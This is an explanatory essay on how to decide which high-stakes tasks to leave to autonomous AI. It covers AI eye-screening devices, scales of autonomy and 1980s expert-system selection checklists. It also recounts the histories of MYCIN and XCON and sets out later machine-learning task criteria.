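# Criteria for giving high-stakes domains to autonomous AI

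## Domains, autonomy and high stakes

An autonomous AI system makes decisions that take effect without a person approving each one. Such systems already screen patients for eye disease and drive taxis. Where a wrong decision can kill or injure someone, or take away their liberty or livelihood, regulators, employers and developers have to choose which jobs to leave to an autonomous system and which to keep under a person's approval. Their choice depends on whether anyone can recognise a right answer, how harmful errors are and whether anyone can undo them, how much evidence developers can gather beforehand, whether human review catches mistakes, how scarce experts are, and which decisions the law requires a person to make.

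In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the sale of IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. According to Reuters' *U.S. FDA approves AI device to detect diabetic eye disease* (2018), it was the first device with FDA authorisation to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. The program either finds more than mild retinopathy and refers the patient to an eye care professional, or does not and recommends another screening in 12 months, according to the American College of Physicians' *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018). If the program only drafted the result, and a doctor looked at the photographs before signing, it would make the same mistakes but the doctor would have a chance to notice them. When IDx-DR wrongly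 clears a patient on its own, the patient goes home for a year and no clinician has looked at the scan.

### Domain, task and case

A domain is a field of work with its own tasks, experts and rules. Medicine is a domain, and eye screening and taxi driving are smaller ones. A task is one kind of job within a domain, and a case is a single instance of a task, such as screening one patient or driving one trip.

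Medicine is too broad to be usefully judged as suitable or unsuitable for autonomous AI, because it includes reading a retinal photograph, choosing a dose of chemotherapy and telling a family that treatment has stopped working. A single verdict on all these tasks would be wrong for most of them. No one could test it either, because a trial needs a defined group of patients, a defined input and an agreed way of marking the answers.

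It is possible to judge whether an AI is suitable for screening adults for one disease in particular clinics, and regulators already make decisions at about that level of detail. When the FDA (2023) cleared a new version of EyeArt, a rival screening program from the company Eyenuk, the clearance covered two grades of diabetic retinopathy, in adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, using photographs from three named camera models. It did not cover children, screening for glaucoma, or photographs from other cameras. The previous version was cleared for only two of the three cameras. To add the third, along with some software changes, Eyenuk went back to the FDA with a clinical study whose accuracy analysis covered 336 eyes of 171 people.

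Even in a task this narrow, EyeArt does not give a result for every patient. It returns "ungradable" when it cannot use a photograph. In Eyenuk's study, about 1% of participants still had no result after staff dilated their pupils where necessary, and a person has to handle their cases another way.

The same level of detail matters outside medicine. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), written by engineers at ExxonMobil, treats a coding agent's change to a source-code repository as reversible and an agent's commands to an industrial chemical process as irreversible. Both agents write instructions for machines, so asking only whether software is a suitable domain for autonomous AI would group them together.

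### Degrees of autonomy

Engineers who study how people work with machines have long treated automation as a matter of degree. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. A single scale cannot show that a system is highly automatic in one respect and barely automatic in another.

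*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each function to its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. With IDx-DR, clinic staff take the photographs, the software analyses them and selects "refer" or "rescreen", and people carry out the decision by making an appointment and attending it. In the version where a doctor signs a draft, only the selection of the decision differs, but that changes who answers for a missed diagnosis.

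Parasuraman and colleagues also proposed how to choose the levels. Their primary test is how a design affects the performance of the people involved, because automation changes what people do and can give them new coordination work. Reliability and the severity of a bad outcome come second. That order makes sense while a person remains on the job. It is harder to defend where nobody will be checking, and there reliability and severity probably have to come first.

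More recent scales deal with AI agents, which are programs that can take actions with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, criticize researchers for applying the term to systems with quite different abilities. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, avoid part of this problem by defining autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without the user's involvement. They illustrate five levels with one agent, whose model, tools and computer stay the same. At every level, the user asks it for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

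| Level and user's role | What the agent does with the request | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests searches and summarises pages while the user plans and runs the research | Decide every step; the agent acts only on request or with approval |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then works on its share alongside the user | Edit the plan and the agent's work, or take over at any point |
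| 3. Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and asks the user for preferences and expertise | Comment, pause the agent and ask for changes |
| 4. Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle, such as a login, or an action that needs sign-off | Approve or refuse, and set in advance which actions need approval |
| 5. Observer | Delivers a finished report, analysis included | Read the activity log, or switch everything off |

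Feng and colleagues think level 1 suits high-stakes work that demands expertise, and level 4 suits work with many small, low-stakes decisions. They expect the risks of level 5 to outweigh its benefits in most cases, with exceptions such as a closed test environment or material so complex that a user's interventions would make the result worse.

The scale fits general-purpose agents better than it fits a screening device. IDx-DR does nothing until someone gives it photographs, which looks like level 1, but that person cannot influence the result, which looks like level 5. The "user" is also an awkward reference point when several people have an interest in the outcome. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) points out that the person working with an AI system may not have chosen its autonomy level and may not be responsible for the consequences. In a clinic, the manufacturer sets the level, a staff member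 operates the camera, and the patient is the one affected by an error.

The vocabulary of medical billing can also mislead. *CPT Appendix S*, the American Medical Association's guide to describing AI in its codes for medical services, sorts software into assistive, augmentative and autonomous, and divides the autonomous class into three levels. At level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment and a physician accepts or rejects it. At level II, the software acts unless someone stops it in time. At level III, it starts treatment itself while physicians review how it performs. A draft diagnosis awaiting a signature could therefore count as "autonomous" at level I. The useful distinction for deciding what to hand over to AI is whether a decision waits for a person's approval, as it does at level I.

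### Expert systems and learned systems

An expert system is a program that reasons with rules its builders wrote down from interviews with human experts. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford University in the 1970s, is a well-known early example. It identified the bacteria behind severe infections and recommended antibiotics, using rules such as "if the organism has this shape and the patient has that history, suspect this species." *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, from a 1984 book on the project, uses the term "knowledge engineering" for mapping an expert's knowledge into a program. The book's chapter *Knowledge Engineering* adds textbooks, databases and the builders' own experience as possible sources. Builders can write a rule like MYCIN's only if someone can put the knowledge into words, but a doctor who doubts the program's advice can then read the rule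 and dispute it. The method suited some work much better than other work, so builders in the 1980s drew up checklists for choosing domains.

A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data, or from trial and feedback, rather than from rules that people write. To build one that reads retinal photographs, developers collect many photographs labelled by experts, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Large language models, which power chatbots and most current agents, learn from huge quantities of text and then from feedback on their answers. EyeArt is also a learned system, so a doctor cannot look up the rule it uses to tell a diseased eye from a healthy one, and trust in it has to rest on tests with new cases. Eyenuk ran its study at six sites that had contributed no training data, and the graders who set the reference answers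 did not see EyeArt's results.

### High stakes

A task is high-stakes if errors in it can cause death, serious injury, loss of liberty, livelihood or rights, or large-scale damage. The definition depends on how bad an error could be, not how often errors happen, so a task stays high-stakes however good a system becomes at it. A small mistake in one benefit payment may not ruin anyone, but software can repeat it for a million claimants before anyone notices. Stakes also differ between tasks in the same building, and sometimes in the same program. In a hospital, setting insulin doses is high-stakes, while sending appointment reminders usually is not.

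*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) provides some data on how stakes and autonomy combine. Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to score 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a piece of code or sending a message) from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, then averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Automated checks on the health of computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals around laboratories averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. Few groups scored high on both. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible.

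These are a model's estimates of isolated actions by one company's customers in late 2025 and early 2026, and Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest actions were tests. They are reasonable evidence that risk and autonomy vary separately from task to task, but they don't reliably show how much high-stakes work agents do alone today, particularly because Anthropic expected such work to become more common.

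### Ability, need and permission

Arguments about handing work to AI often fail to separate three questions: whether a system can do the task, whether there is enough need for it, and whether it should act alone. A clinic with no eye specialist would badly need screening even if IDx-DR were useless, and a program might draft flawless wills for a town that already has plenty of lawyers. Need affects whether a system should act alone, because it determines what patients or clients would get without the system, but it is not evidence that the system can do the task.

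People easily confuse what an AI agent can do with what it is allowed to do. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice, since a developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step or let a weak one run freely on a simple task. But the autonomy test they outline starts an agent on a set of tasks without help, adds help until it reaches a pass mark, and assigns a level based on how much help it needed. An agent that passes alone would count as level 5. This test measures ability, and a developer might still have good reasons to make such an agent ask before acting.

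People tend to give AI agents more autonomy as they get used to them. Anthropic measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, worked before stopping, and found that the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, whereas gains in ability alone would have produced jumps. Newer users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they had not simply stopped watching. Still, familiarity is a weak basis for extending autonomy in work where one mistake can kill.

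Zheng and colleagues propose a more deliberate procedure. Reviewers first rate what an agent can do on a five-step scale. That rating caps the autonomy they may grant, on a second five-step scale that runs from single actions at a person's command to delegated authority over whole operations. The reviewers then ask whether the risk at the proposed level of autonomy is acceptable, given the possible impact, whether people can reverse the agent's actions, and who is accountable. If it is not, they lower the autonomy by one step and ask again. An application that is too risky even at the lowest step goes back for redesign. Zheng and colleagues compare this to a workplace, where an employee may be able to do something and still need a manager's approval.

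The cap on autonomy is the doubtful part. Zheng and colleagues place pattern-recognition models at the lowest level of ability, which allows only the lowest level of autonomy, where the person who called on the system corrects its errors directly. They also say that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tightly limited scope, and IDx-DR fits only under that exception. It can do very little, yet it issues its result without a clinician's interpretation, and the staff who run it may have no training in reading a retina. Reviewers of such a device need to know how well it does its one task on the patients it will actually see, and a rating of its general ability would give them almost no information about that.

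## How builders of expert systems chose their domains

To build an expert system, a knowledge engineer might interview a specialist for months, turn the specialist's knowledge into rules, test the rules on old cases and go back to the specialist when the answers were wrong. A company that chose a bad domain might not find out until it had spent most of its budget. During the 1980s several builders therefore published conditions that a domain should meet before anyone started work.

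Builders were cautious because the programs were weak. Hazen (1988), in the master's thesis *How Can Air Force Civil Engineers Use Expert Systems?*, repeats an earlier list of seven abilities that human experts have. Experts solve problems, explain their solutions, learn from experience, reorganise what they know, break rules when a case calls for it, judge which information matters, and get worse only gradually as cases become less familiar. Expert systems could do the first three to some extent and the other four not at all, so a good domain was one where a program could be useful despite these limits.

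### Waterman's three tests

Hazen, an Air Force captain, took most of the criteria in the thesis from Donald Waterman's textbook *A Guide to Expert Systems* (1986). Waterman advised building an expert system only if it was possible, justified and appropriate, and set conditions for each test.

| Test | What must hold | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | All seven | Genuine experts exist; they agree on solutions; they can explain their methods; the task takes only cognitive skill; it needs no common sense; it is not too difficult; it is not poorly understood |
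| Justified | Any one of five | A solution has a high payoff; the organisation is losing the expertise; the expertise is scarce; many places need it; the work takes place in a hostile environment |
| Appropriate | All five | The task consists of manipulating symbols; it calls for heuristics (rules of thumb); it is not too easy; it has practical value; it is of manageable size |

With P, J and A standing for the conditions in each row, the whole scheme is one logical expression:

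Building an expert system is warranted only if all of conditions P1 to P7, at least one of J1 to J5, and all of A1 to A5 are met.

A candidate domain therefore had to meet at least one of the five conditions in the "justified" row and all 12 of the others. A domain with all five justifications still failed if, for example, its experts could not explain their methods.

Most of the conditions for an expert system to be possible follow from how builders obtained their rules, which was by interviewing experts. Without genuine experts, there is nobody to interview. If the experts disagree, a program that follows one of them will look wrong to the others, and if they can't put their methods into words, the knowledge engineer has nothing to write down. Waterman also excluded tasks that depend on refined senses, such as a wine connoisseur's smell. A task was too difficult if it took an expert days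 or weeks or if the expert could not teach it to a novice, and poorly understood if solving it still needed basic research.

The conditions on appropriateness kept builders from using an expert system where something simpler would do. Waterman called expert systems a last resort, for problems that mathematics or a clever algorithm could not solve. Hazen suggests a "telephone test" for whether a task consists of manipulating symbols, which a task passes if an expert, given enough time, could talk a novice through it by phone. Reading retinal photographs would probably have failed the test, since much of the skill is in seeing. EyeArt's developers could still automate the task because a learned system can acquire a skill from labelled examples without anyone explaining it.

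Each of the five justifications is a kind of need. A hostile environment, for example, counted in favour of a system because the organisation would risk a program instead of an expert. But no condition covered the danger that a wrong answer might pose to anyone else.

Waterman could leave that out more safely than a developer of an autonomous system could, because these programs advised a person. The user also made some of the other conditions easier to meet. Common sense was an obstacle only if the task demanded more of it than the user had. Hazen's questionnaire likewise allows that a task needing common sense or a trained eye may still be suitable if the user can supply it. Waterman wanted human judgement to temper the program's advice, partly because a program without common sense may not recognise that a question has no answer, and may give an unsuspecting user an impossible answer.

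The same condition becomes much stricter when nobody is there to supply the missing common sense. A task may have suited an expert system in 1986 only because a person handled the parts that needed it.

### Prerau's list and a trial of the criteria

The year before Waterman's book, Prerau (1985) published a longer list in *Selection of an Appropriate Domain for an Expert System*. The list came out of a large expert system project at GTE Laboratories, where the team used it to compare possible domains and revised it as they went. Hazen reprints the list, which has 53 entries.

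Many of Prerau's entries match Waterman's conditions, sometimes with numbers attached. The task should take an expert more than a few minutes and no more than a few hours, and the program should need several hundred rules or other important concepts, although thousands might be workable. Prerau handled disagreement among experts differently from Waterman. He recommended getting the knowledge for any one part of the domain mainly from a single expert, and giving one person the final say if several contributed. This makes the rules consistent but doesn't ensure that they are correct. He also wanted experts to agree on whether the system's results were good, since otherwise people could challenge the results even if the program copied its own expert perfectly.

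Twelve of the 53 entries concern the managers and users whom the system would affect. Prerau wanted a senior manager to protect the project, users who would welcome it, and little disruption to how they already worked. He also warned about office politics. Written rules could embarrass a company by recording, for instance, that it treated some customers better than others.

Prerau came closer than Waterman to discussing errors. He preferred tasks in which users could tolerate some wrong or less than ideal results, because builders could put the system into use sooner and users would accept it more easily. He added that a program's mistakes would upset users less in a domain where even the best experts were often wrong. This is sensible advice about acceptance but a poor guide to safety, because an error about a dangerous illness harms the patient just as much when experts are often wrong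 about that illness too.

Another entry on Prerau's list is more useful for deciding what a system may do alone. He thought a system could go into use while it covered only part of a task, if it was easy to tell whether a given case fell within that part. Deferral, which means passing a case to a person because the system is too likely to be wrong on it, also requires an easy way to tell which cases the system can handle. EyeArt's "ungradable" result is a modern example of deferral.

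Hazen thought 53 entries were too many for a first survey of ideas, and made a questionnaire of 23. It contained all of Waterman's conditions, some of Prerau's, and a few from Major Stephen Cross, who ran an Air Force office for applications of artificial intelligence. Cross advised checking how much a field's methods had changed in the past three to five years, because a program takes too long to build and update if the knowledge keeps shifting. Hazen put the questions most likely to eliminate an idea first.

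Hazen then interviewed eight experienced Air Force civil engineers. They first tried a small expert system that picks a wine to go with a meal, to see what such programs do. Then they proposed uses in their own work and answered the questions about each one. Hazen merged their 21 ideas into 15 proposals. In a second round, each engineer ranked five proposals by likely benefit to the Air Force, and could not vote for an idea that only they had proposed.

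Only one of the 15 proposals met every condition. It was a program to help new clerks sort incoming requests for repairs and other work, and it did not make the final five. Two of the finalists had serious problems under Waterman's first condition. One would have planned which engineering units to send to war, and the other would have prepared bases for new types of aircraft. In each case, an engineer who proposed the idea doubted that genuine experts existed.

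Hazen's explanation is that the engineers most wanted expert systems in the areas where knowledge was weakest, which they wished someone would define better. An expert system could not supply the missing knowledge, although Hazen thought that trying to build one might help to clarify the area.

The answers also depended on who gave them. Engineers said four times that an idea lay in a fast-changing field, and in three of those cases another engineer disagreed. Hazen had expected yes or no answers but received many "maybes", and ended up recommending percentage scales for four of the questions. Replies about whether a task was of manageable size were mostly vague. The trial shows how hard the criteria were to apply, but not whether they identified projects that would succeed, because nobody built any of the systems during the study.

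One engineer proposed an expert system to help engineers choose which strip of a bombed runway aircraft should use, given the positions of the damage and of live bombs. The engineer's only reservation was that a conventional program or computer-aided design might be easier. A bad choice could destroy an aircraft and kill its crew, but none of the questionnaire's 23 questions gave the engineer a reason to mention this.

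### Slagle and Wick's score

Yes-or-no conditions can rule out projects, but they don't rank the ones that are left. Slagle and Wick (1988) turned the conditions into a score in *A Method for Evaluating Candidate Expert System Applications*. They had spent four years at the University of Minnesota trying out applications for their own expert system shell, a program that reasons with rules the builder adds. They started from Prerau's list and arranged 40 features under three headings: the users and their managers, the task, and the expert.

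They called 24 of the features essential, meaning that the technology of the time could not succeed without them. The other 16 were desirable, meaning that a project would be harder without them. The method works as follows:

1. The team gives each feature a weight from 0 to 10 for its importance, and keeps the weights the same for every candidate so that nobody can adjust them to suit a favourite.
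2. The team gives each candidate a value from 0 (absent) to 10 (fully present) on each essential feature.
3. If a candidate has a value of 3 or less on an essential feature whose weight is above 5, the team tries to change the application to raise the value. If that fails, the team discards the candidate.
4. The team scores the surviving candidates on the desirable features, and calculates an overall value for each.

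The overall value is a weighted average:

Overall value = sum of (weight × value) ÷ sum of weights, taken over all 40 features.

Slagle and Wick worked through two real requests they received at about the same time. A power company wanted a system to help inspectors judge whether a concrete dam might fail, and a dating service wanted one to match its clients.

| | Total weight | Dam inspection | Dating service |
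|---|---|---|---|
| 24 essential features | 214 | 2,064 | 1,581 |
| 16 desirable features | 71 | 586 | 413 |
| All 40 features | 285 | 2,650 | 1,994 |
| Overall value | | 2,650 ÷ 285 = 9.30 | 1,994 ÷ 285 = 7.00 |

The dam project lost few points. Its main weakness on the essential features was that an inspector has to judge cracks and discolouration by eye, whereas the form gives higher scores to tasks that need no physical skill. Slagle and Wick gave it 7 out of 10 on that feature. Because the feature has a weight of 10, the three missing points removed 30 of a possible 2,850, which lowered the final value by about a tenth of a point. They used the same arithmetic to find where changing a project would help most, multiplying a feature's weight by the points it was missing and dividing by the sum of all the weights.

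The dating service's staff distrusted the idea and thought their customers would dislike having a computer match them. Slagle and Wick called this a fatal flaw, yet the project scored 7.00 and passed the discard rule. Its lowest values on essential features were 4s, just above the cut-off. It had zeros for management's commitment to follow-on work and for whether the expert felt safe from the system, but the discard rule did not apply to these desirable features. An additive score can hide a fatal flaw in this way, unlike a gate, which is a condition that a domain must meet whatever its strengths elsewhere.

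None of the 40 features concerns the harm a wrong answer could do. The closest is an essential feature, that the task does not require optimal results. Slagle and Wick explain that this means a reasonable number of errors should be acceptable. They gave the dam 10 for this feature and the dating service 8, which, taken literally, means that looking for signs of a failing dam leaves more room for error than arranging a date.

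They probably meant something narrower. An inspector can do a good job without finding a mathematically best answer, and they described the system as an "intelligent assistant to the inspector". A person would still have looked at the dam and reported on it. But the power company also wanted the system to let a less experienced inspector do the job. The person who was supposed to catch the program's mistakes would then have known less than the inspectors who had worked without it.

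Adding harm to the form as one more feature would hardly change the result. Suppose a 41st feature, "a wrong answer does little harm", has the maximum weight of 10, and the dam scores 0 on it while the dating service scores 10. The dam's value falls to 2,650 ÷ 295, or 8.98, and the dating service's rises to 2,094 ÷ 295, or 7.10, so the dam still scores much higher. If the new feature is essential, however, the discard rule applies to the dam's zero. The builders would have to change the project until errors did less harm, for example by requiring a senior engineer to check every report, or give it up.

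### MYCIN: good advice that nobody used

MYCIN, the Stanford program that recommended antibiotics, is useful for comparing the checklists with results because its builders tested its advice unusually carefully and later explained why doctors never used it. They built it before the checklists existed, so the comparison is in hindsight.

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested the program on meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records, including at least one each of bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. The task was to choose drugs before the laboratory had identified the cause. Five specialists on Stanford's faculty, a more junior specialist, a resident (a doctor in training) and a medical student each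 prescribed treatment from a written summary of each case. The team ran MYCIN on the same summaries and added the treatment each patient had received to the set of prescriptions.

Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all ten prescriptions for each case. They did not know who had written each one, or that one of the prescribers was a computer program. Each specialist marked each prescription as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable.

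| Prescriber | Share of 80 ratings that were "equivalent" or "acceptable" | Cases (of 10) in which the treatment missed a treatable microbe |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 0 |
| Junior specialist | 60% | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 55.5% on average (42.5% to 62.5%) | 0 or 1 each |
| Resident | 45% | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 3 |

MYCIN did at least as well as the specialists, which was impressive for a program made of written rules, but it beat the best of them by only 52 favourable ratings to 50. The statistical test showed only that the ten prescribers were not all equally good, not that MYCIN was the best. Ten cases are also very few. Yu and colleagues explained that eight busy specialists could not have judged many more, that they had chosen hard cases on purpose, and that MYCIN had gone through several hundred others in less formal testing.

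Like MYCIN, the hospital's own doctors never missed a treatable microbe, but they did so by prescribing more drugs. In eight of the ten cases they gave two or three drugs, and in six of those eight, one or none would have been enough. MYCIN was more selective, which matters because unnecessary drugs can be toxic and lead to further infections.

The ratings fit poorly with Waterman's condition that experts agree on solutions. The top-rated prescriber satisfied outside specialists only 65% of the time. In one case, MYCIN and four of the eight judges prescribed penicillin alone, but the other four judges wanted a second drug as well and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable. Applied strictly, the condition would have ruled out the domain in which MYCIN did well. Its builders admit in *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of their 1984 book, that experts disagreed strongly about how to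 state what they knew. The builders handled this by attaching rough strengths to the rules and letting several pieces of evidence support the same conclusion, so that no single rule had to be exactly right.

They emphasize agreement less in their own description of suitable problems. They looked for problems whose answers come from a fixed list, such as MYCIN's 120 organisms, and in which the program explains one snapshot of data instead of monitoring a changing situation. The problem should be hard enough that practitioners often consult a textbook or an expert, but should not take the expert dozens of hours. It should also be narrow enough that a limited vocabulary covers every case.

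MYCIN fitted that description well, and its builders originally planned to try it on hospital wards. They never did, and they stopped developing its medical knowledge in 1978. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of the book, explains why the builders expected doctors to reject it. Evidence showed that doctors often chose antibiotics badly, but most were satisfied with their choices and did not feel they needed help. To use MYCIN, a doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a series of questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. A consultation could take half an hour or even an hour.

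The builders had their own problems. Two of the infectious disease specialists on the project were leaving Stanford, money to extend the program's medical knowledge was hard to find, and the team had become more interested in fixing the program's design in a new project. Within five years the medical knowledge was out of date because new antibiotics had changed the treatment of several common infections.

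Later accounts sometimes give a different explanation for MYCIN's failure to reach clinics. *Artificial Intelligence Based Approaches to Identify Molecular Determinants of Exceptional Health*, which came out of a workshop at the US National Institute on Aging, attributes it to legal concerns and 30 minutes of data entry. Yu and colleagues did list legal implications among the questions still open in 1979, but the builders' chapter, which is the better source for their own decision, attributes that decision to logistics, staff and funding.

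Most of Waterman's conditions would not have predicted this outcome, since MYCIN had real experts, a narrow task and a clear need. Prerau's entries on users come much closer to predicting it, because he asked whether users would welcome the system and whether it would disturb their routine.

The Stanford team had drawn similar lessons years before Prerau's list, and chose its next domain with them in mind. ONCOCIN advised doctors treating cancer patients under experimental chemotherapy plans. Written documents already set out the core of each plan, so the team needed to learn much less from interviews. Doctors already filled in a paper form for each patient, and ONCOCIN replaced it with a screen that took five to seven minutes to complete. The system entered limited use in a Stanford clinic in May 1981. Doctors could accept or change its treatment recommendations, so ONCOCIN remained an adviser,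 as MYCIN would have been.

### XCON and the cost of upkeep

XCON, also known as R1, became the standard example of a commercially successful expert system. Digital Equipment Corporation let customers choose the parts of their VAX-11 computers, and some orders left out essential parts or combined parts that would not work together. *R1* (McDermott, 1981) describes how the program takes a customer's order, works out what to add or replace, and draws diagrams of how the 90 or so components fit together. McDermott developed it at Carnegie Mellon University, and Digital's manufacturing organisation used it regularly from January 1980.

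Configuring computers was a good choice by nearly every standard on the lists. *R1 And Beyond* (Polit, 1984), an account from inside Digital, reports that technical editors had been checking each order by hand and writing the assembly instructions. The editors had become a bottleneck, and many earlier attempts to automate the job had failed. So experts existed, Digital's managers already knew they had a problem, and conventional programs had not solved it.

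The lists barely mention another advantage of the domain, which is that its mistakes do limited harm. A wrong configuration causes inconvenience and expense, but it is very unlikely to injure anyone, and people can usually fix it by sending another part. Digital could therefore use XCON while it was still incomplete, whereas the same approach in medicine would have meant learning from mistakes made on patients. The first version, with about 750 rules, handled many of the orders it received but needed correction and extension before the company could depend on it.

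XCON's success depended on continual work, because new options kept appearing and someone had to write rules for them. It had about 1,000 rules when Digital's staff took over its maintenance, and 2,500 by the time Polit wrote, when it was configuring every VAX-11 system the company built in the United States. The staff who took over were mostly engineers with no background in AI, and none of them knew the language McDermott's group had written the program in. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon to learn the job. Digital later trained people for this work with a 14-week course and then a nine-month apprenticeship.

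Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Other specialists also looked at how quickly a domain changed. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, considered programming directly in Lisp, the usual language of AI research, suitable for applications with a small body of knowledge that did not need to change often. Prerau would have accepted XCON, since he allowed a changing domain if the changes only meant updating particular rules. But neither his 53 entries nor Slagle and Wick's 40 features include having trained people to maintain the system once it is in use.

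### How the early systems fared

XCON and MYCIN are famous, so they are probably not typical. In *Early Expert Systems*, Gill (1995) used a catalogue of commercial expert systems compiled in 1987, traced many of them by telephone, and asked what had happened to each one. About a third were still thriving. Most of the others had fallen into disuse or been abandoned between 1987 and 1992.

Gill found that many of these systems were short-lived, often because users did not accept them, the company could not keep their developers, the handover from development to maintenance went badly, or the organisation's priorities changed. Poor technical performance and disappointing economic results did not explain their short lives. MYCIN had run into versions of all four of the problems Gill found before it reached any ward. Prerau, and Slagle and Wick, had covered users' acceptance at length but gave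 far less attention to what happens after a successful launch.

The catalogue probably overstates how well expert systems did, because projects that collapsed during development would have been less likely to be included. The survey also provides little evidence about safety, since a system can meet its owner's technical targets and still make rare, serious mistakes.

*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* gives a much more favorable picture. It draws on publications about business applications and lists 440 expert systems in use, some of which had cut tasks from days to minutes or seconds. The two results are compatible because people tend to write about systems that work, and to do so while the systems are working. Gill asked several years later whether the systems in his survey were still used, so his survey is the better guide to how long a typical system lasted.

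Neither survey tested the selection criteria directly. Yoon, Guimaraes and O'Neal (1995), in *Exploring the factors associated with expert systems success*, came somewhat closer, using information from 69 managers of expert system projects at IBM. They examined eight factors proposed by earlier writers and measured success by user satisfaction, which is an imperfect measure because users may be happy with a system whose errors they never discover. Success was associated with good developers, good software tools, the characteristics of the users, and how much users took part in development. The study recommended, among other things, adding the difficulty of the problem to the criteria for choosing applications. Waterman, Prerau, and Slagle and Wick had all included difficulty in their lists years earlier, so either IBM's managers had not been using those lists or the lists had not helped them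 much.

By then, Will and Hardaway (1994) had criticized the advice itself in a short article, *Advice for Building Expert Systems: Precepts or Proverbs?* They complained that much of it was contradictory, and that it came with little or no evidence and little explanation of when it applied. Proverbs have the same problem. For example, "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" give conflicting advice without explaining when to follow it.

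The lists partly support the charge. Prerau preferred domains covered by books, because an expert had already organised some of the knowledge. Slagle and Wick thought a task probably did not need an expert system if an expert could easily write the knowledge down. ONCOCIN, built before either list, took its core knowledge from written plans and reached the clinic, which in hindsight favours Prerau's view. Slagle and Wick also required experts to agree on what counts as a good solution, but gave extra credit to tasks that involve subjective factors. A task can meet both conditions, but the more subjective it is, the less likely experts are to agree.

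The complaint about evidence is harder to answer. Testing a checklist properly would mean scoring many projects before anyone built them, building some with low scores as well as some with high scores, and comparing the results. That would have been expensive, and few companies would have paid for a project they expected to fail. Slagle and Wick suggested a cheaper method, advising teams to keep the completed form for every candidate so that they could correct the weights later. Their article gives the scores for the dam and the dating service, but not the outcome of either project.

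## What learned systems need in place of written rules

The checklists of the 1980s had little evidence behind them, but most of their conditions followed from the fact that builders could program only what somebody had put into words. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell (2017), in *What can machine learning do?*, connect this limit to the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that people know more than they can tell. Most people can recognise a face, ride a bicycle and understand speech, but nobody can explain these skills precisely enough for a programmer to turn them into rules. Waterman's condition that experts must be able to explain their methods therefore ruled out much of what experts do every day.

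Instead of written rules, developers of a learned system need a precisely defined task, a way to measure performance, and experience for the system to learn from, usually a set of examples labelled with the correct outputs.

A learned program's accuracy depends heavily on the source of the correct outputs in its training data. If developers label photographs of skin with doctors' opinions, the program learns to imitate the doctors, including their mistakes. If they use biopsy results, the program can become more accurate than the doctors, as Brynjolfsson and Mitchell report for skin cancer. Biopsies provide ground truth, an independent fact against which anyone can check an answer. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell note that ground truth is hard to obtain for psychiatric diagnosis, hiring and legal cases.

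### The criteria of 2017

Brynjolfsson, an economist, and Mitchell, a computer scientist, listed eight criteria for tasks that suit machine learning. They had in mind the dominant method of the time, training a neural network on labelled examples. Some of the criteria still apply much better than others.

The first two criteria were that a task should turn well-defined inputs into well-defined outputs, and that large sets of example pairs should exist or be possible to create. Both still apply to a program like EyeArt. Language models have loosened them, since they can often give a good answer to a vague request about a task for which nobody collected examples. But testing a system for high-stakes work still requires defined inputs and outputs and a set of cases with known answers, because without them nobody can measure how often the system is wrong. Two warnings that came with the criteria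 also still hold. A learned association may not reflect cause and effect, and a system can absorb biases from its data or miss a factor that the data never recorded.

Another criterion, which excluded tasks that need long chains of reasoning, background knowledge or common sense, largely no longer applies. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites recent advances such as a gold-medal performance at the world finals of a university programming contest and computer-checked, AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about how fluids flow. Common sense is less consistent, and the same researchers collected hundreds of simple questions that trip up leading models.

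Brynjolfsson and Mitchell also excluded work that needs dexterity or mobility, because of the limits of robots more than those of machine learning. Driverless taxis show that these limits are easing, but progress is uneven. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do at most about two minutes' worth of human work when making coffee in the real world.

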